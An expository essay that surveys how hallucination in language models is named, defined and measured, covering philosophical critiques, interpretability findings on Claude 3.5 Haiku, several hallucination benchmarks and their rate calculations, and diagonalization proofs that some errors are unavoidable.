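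Hicks and colleagues also think "hallucination" is a bad metaphor. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, their popular version of the argument in Scientific American, contrasts ChatGPT with Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating toward him. Macbeth's eyesight is almost always reliable but fails on this occasion, whereas ChatGPT does not perceive the world and produces its false sentences by the same procedure as its true ones. The metaphor could also mislead engineers. It implies that better inputs should fix the errors, but in their view connecting chatbots to databases has not fixed them.

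"ChatGPT is bullshit" applies the word "bullshit" to everything ChatGPT produces, including its correct answers. This repeats the claim that all output is hallucination in harsher terms, and it doesn't tell a user which answers to distrust. The paper's view implies that users should be wary of all of them, which is sound advice for someone about to file a legal brief but doesn't much help someone comparing two chatbots.

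In *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) took Frankfurt's idea in another direction, proposing that chatbots play the "language game of bullshit". In Wittgenstein's philosophy, a language game is a way of using words as part of some activity. This framing has the advantage that the charge is about a pattern of language, so it may not depend on whether a program can have attitudes.

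### Confabulation, and doing without metaphors

The technology journalist Benj Edwards argued in 2023 for the term "confabulation" instead of "hallucination". In psychology, people confabulate when they fill a gap in memory with something convincing, without intending to deceive. The word doesn't suggest that a chatbot perceives anything, and it seems to fit an invented court case rather well. Edwards acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect.

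Hicks and colleagues object that "confabulation" still describes a program as if it were a person. They also think it wrongly suggests that something exceptional happens when the answer is false, as though ChatGPT remembered its correct answers and filled gaps only for the rest. In their account, ChatGPT predicts tokens in both cases. Kim and colleagues use the word for a confident error that persists however the question is reworded. Their definition does treat some errors as different in kind from others, but it relies on testing the model's answers rather than on human psychology.

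Pantsar and Fabry reject hallucination, confabulation and bullshit alike as metaphors. They start from conceptual metaphor theory, which holds that a metaphor maps items from a domain people understand onto one they are trying to understand. They identify three ways this can fail. The two domains may be too different, as in "Snakes are just big worms", which leaves out that a snake can kill you. There may be no known workable mapping, as in "Mathematics is poetry". Or the supposedly familiar domain may be obscure, as in "Life is hell".

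They would rather call factual mistakes "issues", because the software is usually running as its programmers intended. They also ask what anyone would lose by giving up mental metaphors altogether. Replacing "hallucination" with "issue" would lose some precision, since "issue" covers a slow server as well as a false birthday. A technical term can also be useful without its original metaphor. OpenAI's paper notes that hallucination in models "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience", then defines the word and keeps using it. A stated definition achieves most of what Pantsar and Fabry want from a good metaphor, provided that readers see it, which most newspaper readers won't.

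Fisher accepts that the comparison with bullshitting is broadly right but thinks Hicks and colleagues applied Frankfurt too quickly. If a program has no mental states, it may not be able to say anything, let alone say it with indifference to the truth. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound without telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning attitudes, as answering a factual question without first assessing whether the content is true or false. On this definition, models bullshit by default, but developers can stop them by adding such a check.

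### Whether the process consults a reference

Fisher's definition makes much of the dispute a question about engineering. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident. ChatGPT described one at a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers watching and Major emerging soaked and smiling. A month later, its answer to the same prompt was that there was no record of the event.

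This looked as if ChatGPT had begun checking its answers, but Fisher adds that other users could still get invented accounts from the same or similar prompts. Random sampling alone can make two runs differ, so the example illustrates how a model that checks its answers should behave, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT was checking them.

Fisher's better evidence is the systems that developers were already connecting to models. ChatGPT could pass a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram|Alpha, a program that calculates the answer from their coordinates. Retrieval systems fetch text from outside sources. Other methods compare a draft with reference texts and could remove or flag anomalies before the user sees them. Each of these uses a reference, so the second step of the argument is false of any assistant that has them.

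Hicks and colleagues answered that a model writes its database query by predicting tokens, just as it writes everything else, so it may request the wrong information or misread the result. That is true, and OpenAI's mathematical analysis of errors also extends to models that search and retrieve. But it shows only that the model can make mistakes when it consults a database, which is a much weaker conclusion than that it never consults one.

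However, Fisher's standard for not bullshitting is very low. A system can meet it while using poor sources and giving false answers. Fisher even allows that a system that released only answers it had assessed as false would not be bullshitting. So a user who learns that a chatbot is not a bullshitter in this sense has learned little about whether to trust it.

A model can also use a reference without any tools. When a user pastes in the Apollo news item and asks for a summary, the model calculates the probability of every token from text that includes the item, although nothing in plain generation compares the finished claims with it. Someone defending the argument could fall back on the narrower premise that the model doesn't check its output. This is fair for a bare model producing text in one pass, and it would explain why a summary can swap Aldrin and Collins even when the item names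 both. But it gives no reason to call an accurate summary a hallucination.

### Familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The first step, that true and false outputs come from one process, is right about the sampling procedure. Below that level, there is evidence that true and false outputs are produced differently, and some of the differences are visible in the outputs. In an example from OpenAI's paper, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked three times for one person's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. At least two of the dates must be wrong, whatever the real birthday is. Repeated sampling won't expose every error, since a model can make the same mistake each time.

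In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for differences inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how some strengthened or suppressed others. Then they changed the strength of particular features to see whether the output changed as expected.

The first test used a name unfamiliar to the model. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no chat formatting, Haiku continued with "Pickleball", as a base model might. When a user asked in the usual chat format which sport Batkin plays, the reply was an apology for not finding a definitive record of him.

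The researchers traced the second response to a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format switches on by default. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the default refusal. The model then answers "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened those features for the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words suggesting uncertainty.

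The mechanism also helps explain an error that occurred without any intervention. Asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the features for known names and answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they reduced the model's tendency to refuse even though it had no correct title. Substantially weakening these features made the model decline. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

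So the model's internal activity when it answers about Jordan differs from its activity when it declines to answer about Batkin. The error about Karpathy seems to have involved the failure of a refusal mechanism that normally stops the model from filling gaps in its knowledge. This counts in favor of "confabulation", or at least against the objection that nothing exceptional happens when an answer is false.

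The finding weakens the premise about references less. These features respond to whether a name is familiar, but the model may still be unable to supply a particular fact about a familiar name, so they are at best a rough internal indicator of what it can answer. The researchers also had not found the whole mechanism. Activating the unknown-name features did not by itself make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The evidence also comes from one model and a handful of prompts.

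### Mistaken generalization in an open world

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025) also treats hallucination as a normal product of how models work, but does not apply the word to everything they generate. Xu describes a model as a mapping from an input x to an output f(x), learned from a finite set of examples. If the examples are dots on a graph, the model is a curve drawn through them. Many curves can pass through the same dots and still differ between them. A point on the curve between two dots may turn out to be a fact or a hallucination, and the training examples don't determine which.

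Xu relates this to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a result about learning and optimization. As Xu applies it, nobody can call one learned curve better than another without assuming something about future cases. This is a more exact version of the idea that true and false outputs look alike until someone checks. But Xu calls a point on the curve a hallucination only if it turns out to be wrong.

Even then, not every wrong answer qualifies. Xu distinguishes these sources of error:

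| Source of error | Xu's example | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The world has changed | The capital of China is Chang'an | Outdated knowledge, not hallucination |
| False memorization | Recalling that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s | Type I hallucination |
| False generalization | Inferring from limited observation that the Earth is the center of the universe | Type II hallucination |

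A Type I hallucination conflicts with something in the training data. Developers can in principle correct all of these, because the training data is finite. A Type II hallucination occurs when a model extends what it has learned to a new case and gets it wrong. Xu says this type is inevitable under what he calls the Open World assumption. This assumption holds that an intelligent system must deal with unbounded space, time and tasks, so its past experience may not match the future. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that was fed at the same time every day and expected this to continue, but was then slaughtered.

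Xu agrees that more data and careful training can make hallucination rare or negligible in a "closed world", where future cases resemble the training data. This differs from the closed-world assumption in logic. He also distances himself from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Ziwei Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), a formal impossibility proof, partly because it counts arbitrary errors as hallucination.

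Bowen Xu describes Type II in two different ways. The first description covers any false generalization to a case outside the training data. The later one covers failures to give an answer that is absent from the data "but inferable from a human perspective". An invented birthday for a stranger fits only the first, since no human could infer the date either. The later description therefore leaves out invented personal details, which are among the most familiar hallucinations.

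A more serious problem is the step from "nothing guarantees that the model will be right" to "the model will be wrong". The turkey's expectation was correct every day but one. To show that errors are inevitable, Xu has to assume that the system keeps receiving new cases, has some real chance of getting each one wrong, and keeps answering instead of responding "I don't know". Xu himself says that when problems are unsolvable or too hard to compute, models can avoid a wrong answer by responding that they cannot solve them.

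He replies that a machine which answered only from accurate memory would be no better than a database. A useful system that has been told that 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2 without having seen that question. This is a good argument against refusing every unfamiliar question, but not against refusing selectively. The multiplication example is also an odd choice, because the answer follows with certainty from what the system has been told.

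Selective refusal is still subject to Xu's other argument, about detectors. A second model trained to catch the first one's errors must also generalize to cases outside its training data, and it will misjudge some of them. So will a model that decides for itself when to decline, as Haiku's answer about Karpathy illustrates. Xu therefore gives a plausible reason to expect some errors from any system that goes beyond its training data, and a reason to doubt that the system can identify them all. Errors are inevitable in this sense only if the system is to be useful, since one that refused every question would make no false claims, in an open world or a closed one.

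### Stories and other open-ended tasks

Fiction looks like the best case for saying that no reference exists. Fisher holds that a model's answers are true or false only when the prompt seeks facts, since people who ask for a story neither want nor expect reliable information. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) tries to separate creativity from hallucination by intention. It treats creativity as deliberate and goal-directed, whereas the designer or user typically does not intend a hallucination. The survey accepts a gray zone, because writers can value hallucinated output.

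Suppose a novelist is writing with a chatbot. In chapter one, Ada, a lighthouse keeper, is an only child, but in chapter six the model has her sister arrive by boat. The sister is an error because she contradicts what the novelist has already stipulated, even though no fact about the real world rules her out, since Ada doesn't exist. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the story so far is the reference world. The sister is false in that world, but the color of her boat is undetermined, so the model can choose any color.

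The first sentence of a story may have almost nothing to contradict, but each sentence adds facts that later ones can contradict. Facts about the real world can also constrain a story from the start. If a novelist asks for a realistic thriller set in London in 1940, it would be an error for a character to take the Victoria line, which did not open until 1968. The same journey might be fine in a comic fantasy.

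The novelist decides which source to follow. A novelist who likes the sister can remove the contradiction by deleting "only child" from chapter one. The survey's test of intention handles this poorly, because nobody intended the sister when the model produced her, yet she is now part of the plot. The contradiction may also have been deliberate. If Ada narrates chapter one and is hiding a family quarrel, then "I was an only child" is her lie, and the claim to check is that she said it.

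Some open-ended requests have answers that can't be true or false. If a user asks for bakery names, the suggestions can be dull or unsuitable, but they aren't claims. "Name one paper by Andrej Karpathy" and a request for ten books about lighthouses also have many acceptable answers, but giving a title implies that the work exists, so an answer can be false.

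## What human annotation and benchmarks count

Turning a definition of hallucination into a rate requires checking outputs against the chosen reference and counting the failures. People did this by hand in the early studies. Most current benchmarks, or standard tests with a scoring method, use programs or other language models to do the checking. Published rates range from below 1% to above 90%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count and what they divide the count by.

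### Summaries checked by hand

Maynez and colleagues tested their 2020 definitions on 500 BBC news articles. Each article's one-sentence introduction, written by a journalist, served as the human summary. Four automatic systems trained on about 204,000 other BBC articles and their introductions summarized the same 500. Three annotators then read each of the 2,500 summaries and marked any words that the article did not support, labeling them intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

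| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Extrinsic, but summary true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.0% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 3.4% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 6.6% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | Not checked |

Each figure is a share of one writer's 500 summaries, and a summary can contain both kinds of hallucination. The agreement rule lowers the figures. Annotators marked something in 1,869 (93%) of the systems' 2,000 summaries, but only about 77% met the rule.

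The journalists added unsupported material more often than any of the systems did. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. Even the journalists' intrinsic hallucinations, which combine material from the article in ways it does not support, are not necessarily mistakes. For example, an article might mention Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting the two, and a journalist might then write "President Obama".

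The systems had learned to imitate introductions like these without the journalists' knowledge. Annotators looked up the hallucinated summaries in Wikipedia and Google and found that few were true. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The pooled figure for the four systems is about 94%. For BertS2S, the only one with general pretraining, it is just under 90%, because 64.1% of its summaries contained extrinsic hallucinations and 6.6% contained true ones. In the paper's text, the 6.6% is given as a share of BertS2S's hallucinations, but in the table it is a share of all the system's summaries.

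This test of truth was demanding because the whole summary had to be true and all three annotators had to agree that it was. One false addition was enough to fail a summary. The summary that correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016 would have failed because it also named a "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", who does not exist.

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) judged each addition separately. They labeled the 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries that BART, a newer pretrained system, wrote of articles from the same BBC collection. About 68% came from the article or followed from it. Of the 862 additions, 441 (51%) were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm. The remaining 55 misused something in the article. In one summary, BART changed the article's "Mr Juncker"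 to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which was correct and probably helped readers.

Maynez and colleagues count whole summaries, while Cao and colleagues count individual additions, so their figures don't show that true additions rose from 6% to 51% in a year or two. A summary with one true addition and one false one is a single failure in the first count and one success in two in the second. BART may also have learned more facts than the older systems. Names and numbers are also only part of what a summary can get wrong. A summary that wrongly reports a minister's resignation may still have every name right.

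Cao and colleagues also tried to suppress only the false additions. Their classifier compares a name's probability with and without the article, assuming that the article makes a false name only slightly more probable. It correctly labeled 91% of names and numbers as true or false, compared with 81% for a check of whether the word appears in the article. They then penalized a summarizer during training for names and numbers that the classifier labeled false. The share labeled true rose from 82.8% to 92.5%, while true additions changed little, from 21.4% to 22.4%.

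The same classifier supplied the penalty and evaluated the result, so the summarizer may partly have learned to score well on that classifier. But two separate automatic measures of faithfulness also improved, which suggests that some of the gain was real. If so, a developer can reduce false additions without forbidding all additions.

Later models seem to make a different mix of errors. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 unsupported statements from summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles by the stronger models of the GPT-4 and Llama 3 period. It classed 83% as intrinsic, meaning that the model had misrepresented something in the article, and 17% as additions from outside. Better models may explain part of this change, but the BBC systems were also trained on introductions full of outside facts, whereas the newer models were simply asked to summarize.

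### Checking answers against the training data

Most factual questions to a chatbot come without an article to check the answer against. Bang and colleagues use the model's training data as the reference, with Wikipedia standing in for it. Their benchmark, HalluLens, has three tasks for extrinsic hallucination:

- **PreciseWikiQA** has 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. A language model writes them from Wikipedia pages at ten levels of difficulty, from obscure to well connected. A judge model then classifies each answer as a refusal, correct, incorrect or unverifiable. The last two both count as hallucination.
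- **LongWiki** has 250 questions that need at least a paragraph. A model splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages. The main score also rewards the number of supported claims, up to 32, so that a model can't win by writing one safe sentence.
- **NonExistentRefusal** asks about things that don't exist. Some are animals, plants, bacteria and medicines whose names recombine words from real ones, such as "Penapis lusitanica". Others are businesses, events and products that language models made up. Any answer that treats the thing as real is a hallucination.

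Using new questions for each evaluation makes it less likely that a model has memorized the test. Bang and colleagues found that a model's PreciseWikiQA results varied by only about one percentage point between question sets.

They tested 13 models, all from 2024, so the numbers are now more useful for showing how the tasks behave than for choosing a model. Four of the models illustrate the range:

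| Model | Short questions declined | Attempts that were wrong | Unsupported claims in long answers | Nonexistent things accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 43% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 55% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 61% | 86% |

GPT-4o gave the best-supported long answers of these four, but it accepted far more nonexistent things as real than either Llama model. It accepted 66% of the recombined species and medicine names, compared with 19% of the made-up businesses, events and products.

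PreciseWikiQA doesn't quite fit the definition, because the judge compares each answer only with one drawn from a Wikipedia page. A model that repeats a popular misconception from its training data would fail the question without hallucinating in Bang and colleagues' sense. The task about nonexistent things has less of this problem, since no document should describe them.

HalluLens uses three existing tests for intrinsic hallucination. One is the company Vectara's leaderboard for summaries. ANAH 2.0 gives the model a question and correct reference text, while FaithEval gives it text that contradicts itself or is factually wrong. FaithEval is therefore the test that would detect a model that corrects its source when it should report what the source says.

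Ravichander and colleagues looked for the facts in the training text. Their benchmark gives models 10,923 prompts across nine tasks, and they ran it on 14 models. They sorted selected errors into three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the training data contained the false claim, or contained something that became false out of context.
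- **Type C:** the training data contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

An error can be both Type A and Type B if the data contains both versions.

The mix of error types differed by task. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the correct one was often in the data. When they described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the data rarely had a document naming both people, so few of those errors were Type B. But of 29 package names that Llama 3 70B made up when writing Python programs, 21 appeared in a large public collection of web text. Some were the names of files in someone's own project, some of packages that no longer existed, and others of components inside other packages.

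Most of these matches are indirect, because developers rarely publish their training data. Of the models in the package study, only OLMo had public data, where the figure was 28 of 73. For the Llama and GPT models, Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections that may differ from the models' training data. Finding a name in the data also doesn't show that the model took it from there.

Ravichander and colleagues count Type B errors as hallucinations, while Bang and colleagues, in HalluLens, exempt claims that the training data supports. Deciding whether the data supports a claim is harder than searching it for a name. For example, a web page that mentions a package called "my_class" in someone's private code does not support the claim that the public can download it.

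Results also varied by task. GPT-4's hallucination score was 3% for summaries, 4% for software packages, 13% for biographies and 86% for yes-or-no questions. Those questions asked whether a number was prime, whether a senator matching a description existed, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. The 86% is hard to interpret because the right answer was "yes" for every prime-number question and "no" for all the others. A model that tended to say "no" would do well on the senators and flights without knowing anything about them. RedPajama 3B, which was much weaker than GPT-4 on most of the other tasks, scored 39% on these questions.

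### Worlds in which the answer is known

Wikipedia and web text are incomplete references. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing models on small worlds whose complete state is recorded by a computer. It uses the definition of hallucination that treats the reference as a variable.

The benchmark has three settings. In the first, the model reads a text description of a game board with rooms, doors, fire and floods, and answers 839 questions about it. In the second, it answers 350 questions about chess positions. These come from real puzzles, with random moves added so that the model can't rely on familiar games. In the third, it reads the command-line records of an AI agent doing software tasks and answers 529 questions about files, commands and results. A program can calculate the correct answers for the first two settings from the board.

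The researchers can also change the model's input while keeping the game world the same. Some game boards include a sign that contradicts what is visible, and the stated rule is that direct observation overrides the sign. Even strong models' answers partly followed the sign. On one game level, Claude Opus 4.6 made more errors with an accurate notice board explaining the rules (42.0% of questions) than without one (28.4%).

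| Model | Game boards | Chess | Command line | Command line, uncertainty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 23.1% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% | 39.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% | 47.1% |

"Thinking" means the model writes out reasoning before it answers. These tests date from May 2026, so they don't include the newest models. The uncertainty questions test whether a model recognizes that the record doesn't determine the answer. GPT-5.5 failed nearly a quarter of them in the longer, messier command-line records, but only 0.1% of the equivalent questions on the game boards.

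An overall rate hides differences between kinds of question. GPT-5.5's 5.0% on the game boards combines 0.4% for reading off what is visible with 25.3% for predicting what will happen next. The overall rate also depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking has a lower published rate (6.4%) than Claude Sonnet 4.6 without thinking (7.2%), but Sonnet's would be lower if the five kinds of question counted equally.

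The definition of hallucination covers chess errors, such as miscalculating which pieces will be undefended after a move, because they are false claims about the board. But most people would call them reasoning errors. In the chess results, GPT-5.5 was wrong 48.3% of the time without thinking and 0.3% with it. This improvement comes from letting the model calculate, so it is little evidence of whether the model would invent a person's birthday.

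The command-line setting is also less tightly controlled than the other two. GPT-5.4 wrote its questions from records of the files and rated how answerable each one was, and the researchers kept only the top-rated ones. A rule-based program then scored answers by comparing them with those in the question set, so if GPT-5.4 misread a record, a model that read it correctly would lose the point. The thinking models could also write up to 16,384 tokens, against 256 for the others. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the gap in scores between the two groups as an upper limit on the real difference in ability.

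### Wrong answers as a share of what?

The rate from AA-Omniscience, a factual test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is probably the easiest to misread. The test covers business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The original *AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 questions, which a language model agent generated from academic and industry sources. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. It has 3,000 questions, and each model gets one attempt, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

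The firm calculates the hallucination rate like this:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had both the highest accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%. The 88% is a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers.

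Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists the lowest hallucination rates as 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A model can get a low rate by recognizing its own limits well or by declining to answer almost everything.

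Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals, so Fable was wrong on about 12% of all questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Fable's rate is more than ten times that of the two Gemini models.

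Anyone quoting these figures should give both the test version and the effort level. Most models have a lower net score on version 1.1 than on the original, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the changed questions rather than a decline in the models.

A model's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. In an invented example, two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 24 wrong, and declines to answer 16. Model B gets 30 right and 14 wrong, and declines to answer 56.

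| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions not answered correctly | 24 of 40 = 60% | 14 of 70 = 20% | B |
| All questions | 24 of 100 = 24% | 14 of 100 = 14% | B |
| Questions attempted | 24 of 84 = 29% | 14 of 44 = 32% | A |

Model B looks three times as good on the first measure and slightly worse on the last, even though both measures score the same answers. The same reversal occurs in the HalluLens results. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 48% of the short questions it attempted, and GPT-4o on 45%. But Llama attempted so few that it was wrong on only about 8% of all the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. The formula that Artificial Analysis uses would give rates of about 9% for Llama and 91% for GPT-4o.

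Different measures suit different users. Someone who has just received an answer wants to know how often the model's attempted answers are wrong. A company that will send every customer question to a chatbot may care more about wrong answers as a share of all questions, and about how many customers get no answer. The Artificial Analysis rate suits a developer who wants to know whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly.

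However, that rate can rise when a model learns something. Suppose model A learns the correct answers to the 16 questions it used to decline. It now gets 76 right and still gets the same 24 wrong. Its hallucination rate rises from 60% to 100%, although it gives no new wrong answers and has become more useful. The firm's overall intelligence index reduces this effect by also counting accuracy, at twice the weight of the hallucination rate. Researchers have separately used benchmarks such as SimpleQA to test whether scoring rules like these teach models to guess.

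Comparing results on attempted questions can also mislead, because the two models didn't attempt the same ones. Model B may have declined the hard questions, which would make its 32% worse than it looks beside Model A's 29%. A fairer comparison would use only the questions both models attempted, but published totals don't allow that.

### Mistakes by the judge

All these rates depend on the checker being right. A program that looks up a software package in an index usually is, but a language model that compares a claim with a passage of text makes errors often enough to matter. Bang and colleagues found that their judge was about 96% accurate on short answers, but for long answers their whole procedure agreed with people only 76.8% of the time. A difference of a few percentage points between two models on LongWiki may therefore mean very little.

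Low hallucination rates are especially hard to trust. In HALoGEN's summarization task, the judge agreed with human annotators on 91% of a sample of 100 statements. Several of the better models had measured rates of only 2% to 4%, lower than the 9% disagreement between the judge and the annotators. If the sample was typical of those models, most of the disagreements must be hallucinations that the judge missed, because wrongly flagging 9% of good statements would have pushed every rate above 4%. GPT-3.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it tied for the lowest rate.

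*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) keeps only the HALoGEN tasks that it describes as checked by programs, to avoid relying on the judgment of language models. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't completely remove models from the checking. One of the remaining tasks is to say how many items in a list meet some condition, and the original benchmark uses Llama 2 70B to extract the listed items from each answer before a program compares them.

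The way an answer is split into claims can change its hallucination rate, even if every claim is judged correctly. For example, the summary "Apollo 11, launched from Texas, landed on the Moon in July 1969" is false as a single claim, so the rate is 100%. If a checker splits it into the launch site, the landing and the date, only the launch site is false and the rate is 33%. A model that surrounds each error with many safe, obvious statements will score better on any measure that divides by the number of claims.

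In the earlier BBC study, too, which system looked better depended on whether the unit was a summary or a word. PtGen produced slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic hallucinations than BertS2S did, but annotators marked more of its words as extrinsic (12,075 against 9,302) because its unsupported passages were longer.

HALoGEN misses some failures. For scientific references, it checks only whether a paper with the cited title exists, so a model can pass by citing a real paper that contradicts its claim. Its scores also don't penalize omissions, so a summary of a drug trial that leaves out the side effects could be scored as having no hallucinations.

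Designers also choose many of the questions because they expect models to fail, so the questions don't represent what people usually ask. HALoGEN includes requests for references that support false statements, such as the claim that chloroquine can cure the coronavirus, and HalluLens includes questions about animals that don't exist. A model that fails 40% of such questions may fail a much smaller share of ordinary ones, or it may fail ordinary ones in ways that the test doesn't cover. To estimate how often a model misleads its users, researchers would need to check a random sample of real conversations, including the many answers for which no convenient reference exists.

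## Proofs that some hallucination is unavoidable

Benchmarks can only show errors in existing models, so several researchers have tried to settle by proof whether every future model will make errors too. Their proofs fall into two families with different definitions of hallucination. In the first, a hallucination is any mismatch between a model's output and the one correct output for that input. In the second, it is a plausible but false output, and the proofs give a minimum error rate for models of a certain kind.

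### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu and colleagues (2024) imagine a "formal world" in which a function f assigns exactly one correct output, f(s), to every input s. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, however much training it receives, its output differs from f(s) for at least one s. One wrong answer among infinitely many inputs is enough, regardless of how plausible the answer is or how confident the model is.

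They require f to be computable, which means that some program always finishes and prints f(s). They treat models as computable functions too.

The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and a list of all possible inputs, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. A table then records every model's answer to every input. In this invented example, the answers are numbers:

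| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **4** | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| h₁ | 3 | **1** | 7 | 5 |
| h₂ | 4 | 0 | **6** | 2 |
| h₃ | 4 | 1 | 7 | **2** |
| f, first version | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| f, second version | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The first version of f adds one to each number on the diagonal, shown in bold. Model h₀ answers 4 to s₀, so the correct answer to s₀ is 5. Model h₁ answers 1 to s₁, so the correct answer to s₁ is 2. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one input, though it can still be right about others, as h₀, h₁ and h₃ are about s₂.

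More training doesn't help, because Xu and colleagues give each model a separate row for every stage of its training. Cantor's pairing function puts all these rows in a single list. Model i after j training examples goes in row (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j, so model 1 after two examples goes in row 8.

The second version of f makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs. For each input sᵢ, f gives an answer that none of the models h₀ to hᵢ gave, which in this example is one more than their largest answer. The first four models answer 2, 5, 2 and 2 to s₃, so the correct answer is 6. Model h₀ is therefore wrong on every input, and in general hₖ is wrong on every input from sₖ onwards, so each model is right on only finitely many inputs.

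The last step covers any single computable model. The model's training stages form a list, so for some f the model makes infinitely many errors.

### What the construction takes for granted

This construction takes the models as given and then defines f, like an examiner who reads every candidate's paper before deciding which answers are correct. The resulting f may be unrelated to launch sites, birthdays or anything else that people ask about.

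Xu and colleagues connect f to ordinary questions by arguing that the formal world is part of the real one. This argument supports the conclusion that no model can be right about every computable question. Their practical warning is about models used as "general problem solvers". The argument doesn't show that a model must be wrong about any particular subject. The launch sites of all the Apollo missions would fit in a short table, and a program that looked them up would make no mistakes.

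Since f is computable, some program always agrees with it, but that program can't be on the list. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the argument with a list of all computable models, so its f can't be computable. If it were, the program that computes it would be on the list, and f would have to differ from itself. The paper acknowledges that its proof needs a ground truth from outside the set of models. But by definition, no program computes an uncomputable function. Any model must also get infinitely many of its values wrong, because if there were only finitely many errors, a programmer could fix them with a lookup table and the function would be computable. This version therefore adds little to the well-known fact that there are questions no computer can answer.

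The definition also forces the model to answer, because "I don't know" is a mismatch unless it happens to be f(s), the only correct output. Xu and colleagues relax this when they discuss practice. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they let a model decline any number of questions before it answers one from outside its training data. Once it answers, they say, it will hallucinate "in some formal world". This is a much weaker claim, since a child who has never seen the sum 5 + 7 and answers 12 is also wrong in some formal world, one where f gives 13.

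*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to models that spread probability over several outputs, and to questions with more than one correct answer. It defines the correct answers so that each model's most probable answer to some input is wrong. It illustrates the limit with the request "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating." Any sentence the model generates fails, because the model was able to generate it. The paper counts a refusal as a failure too, although a model that replied that nobody could meet this request would be telling the truth.

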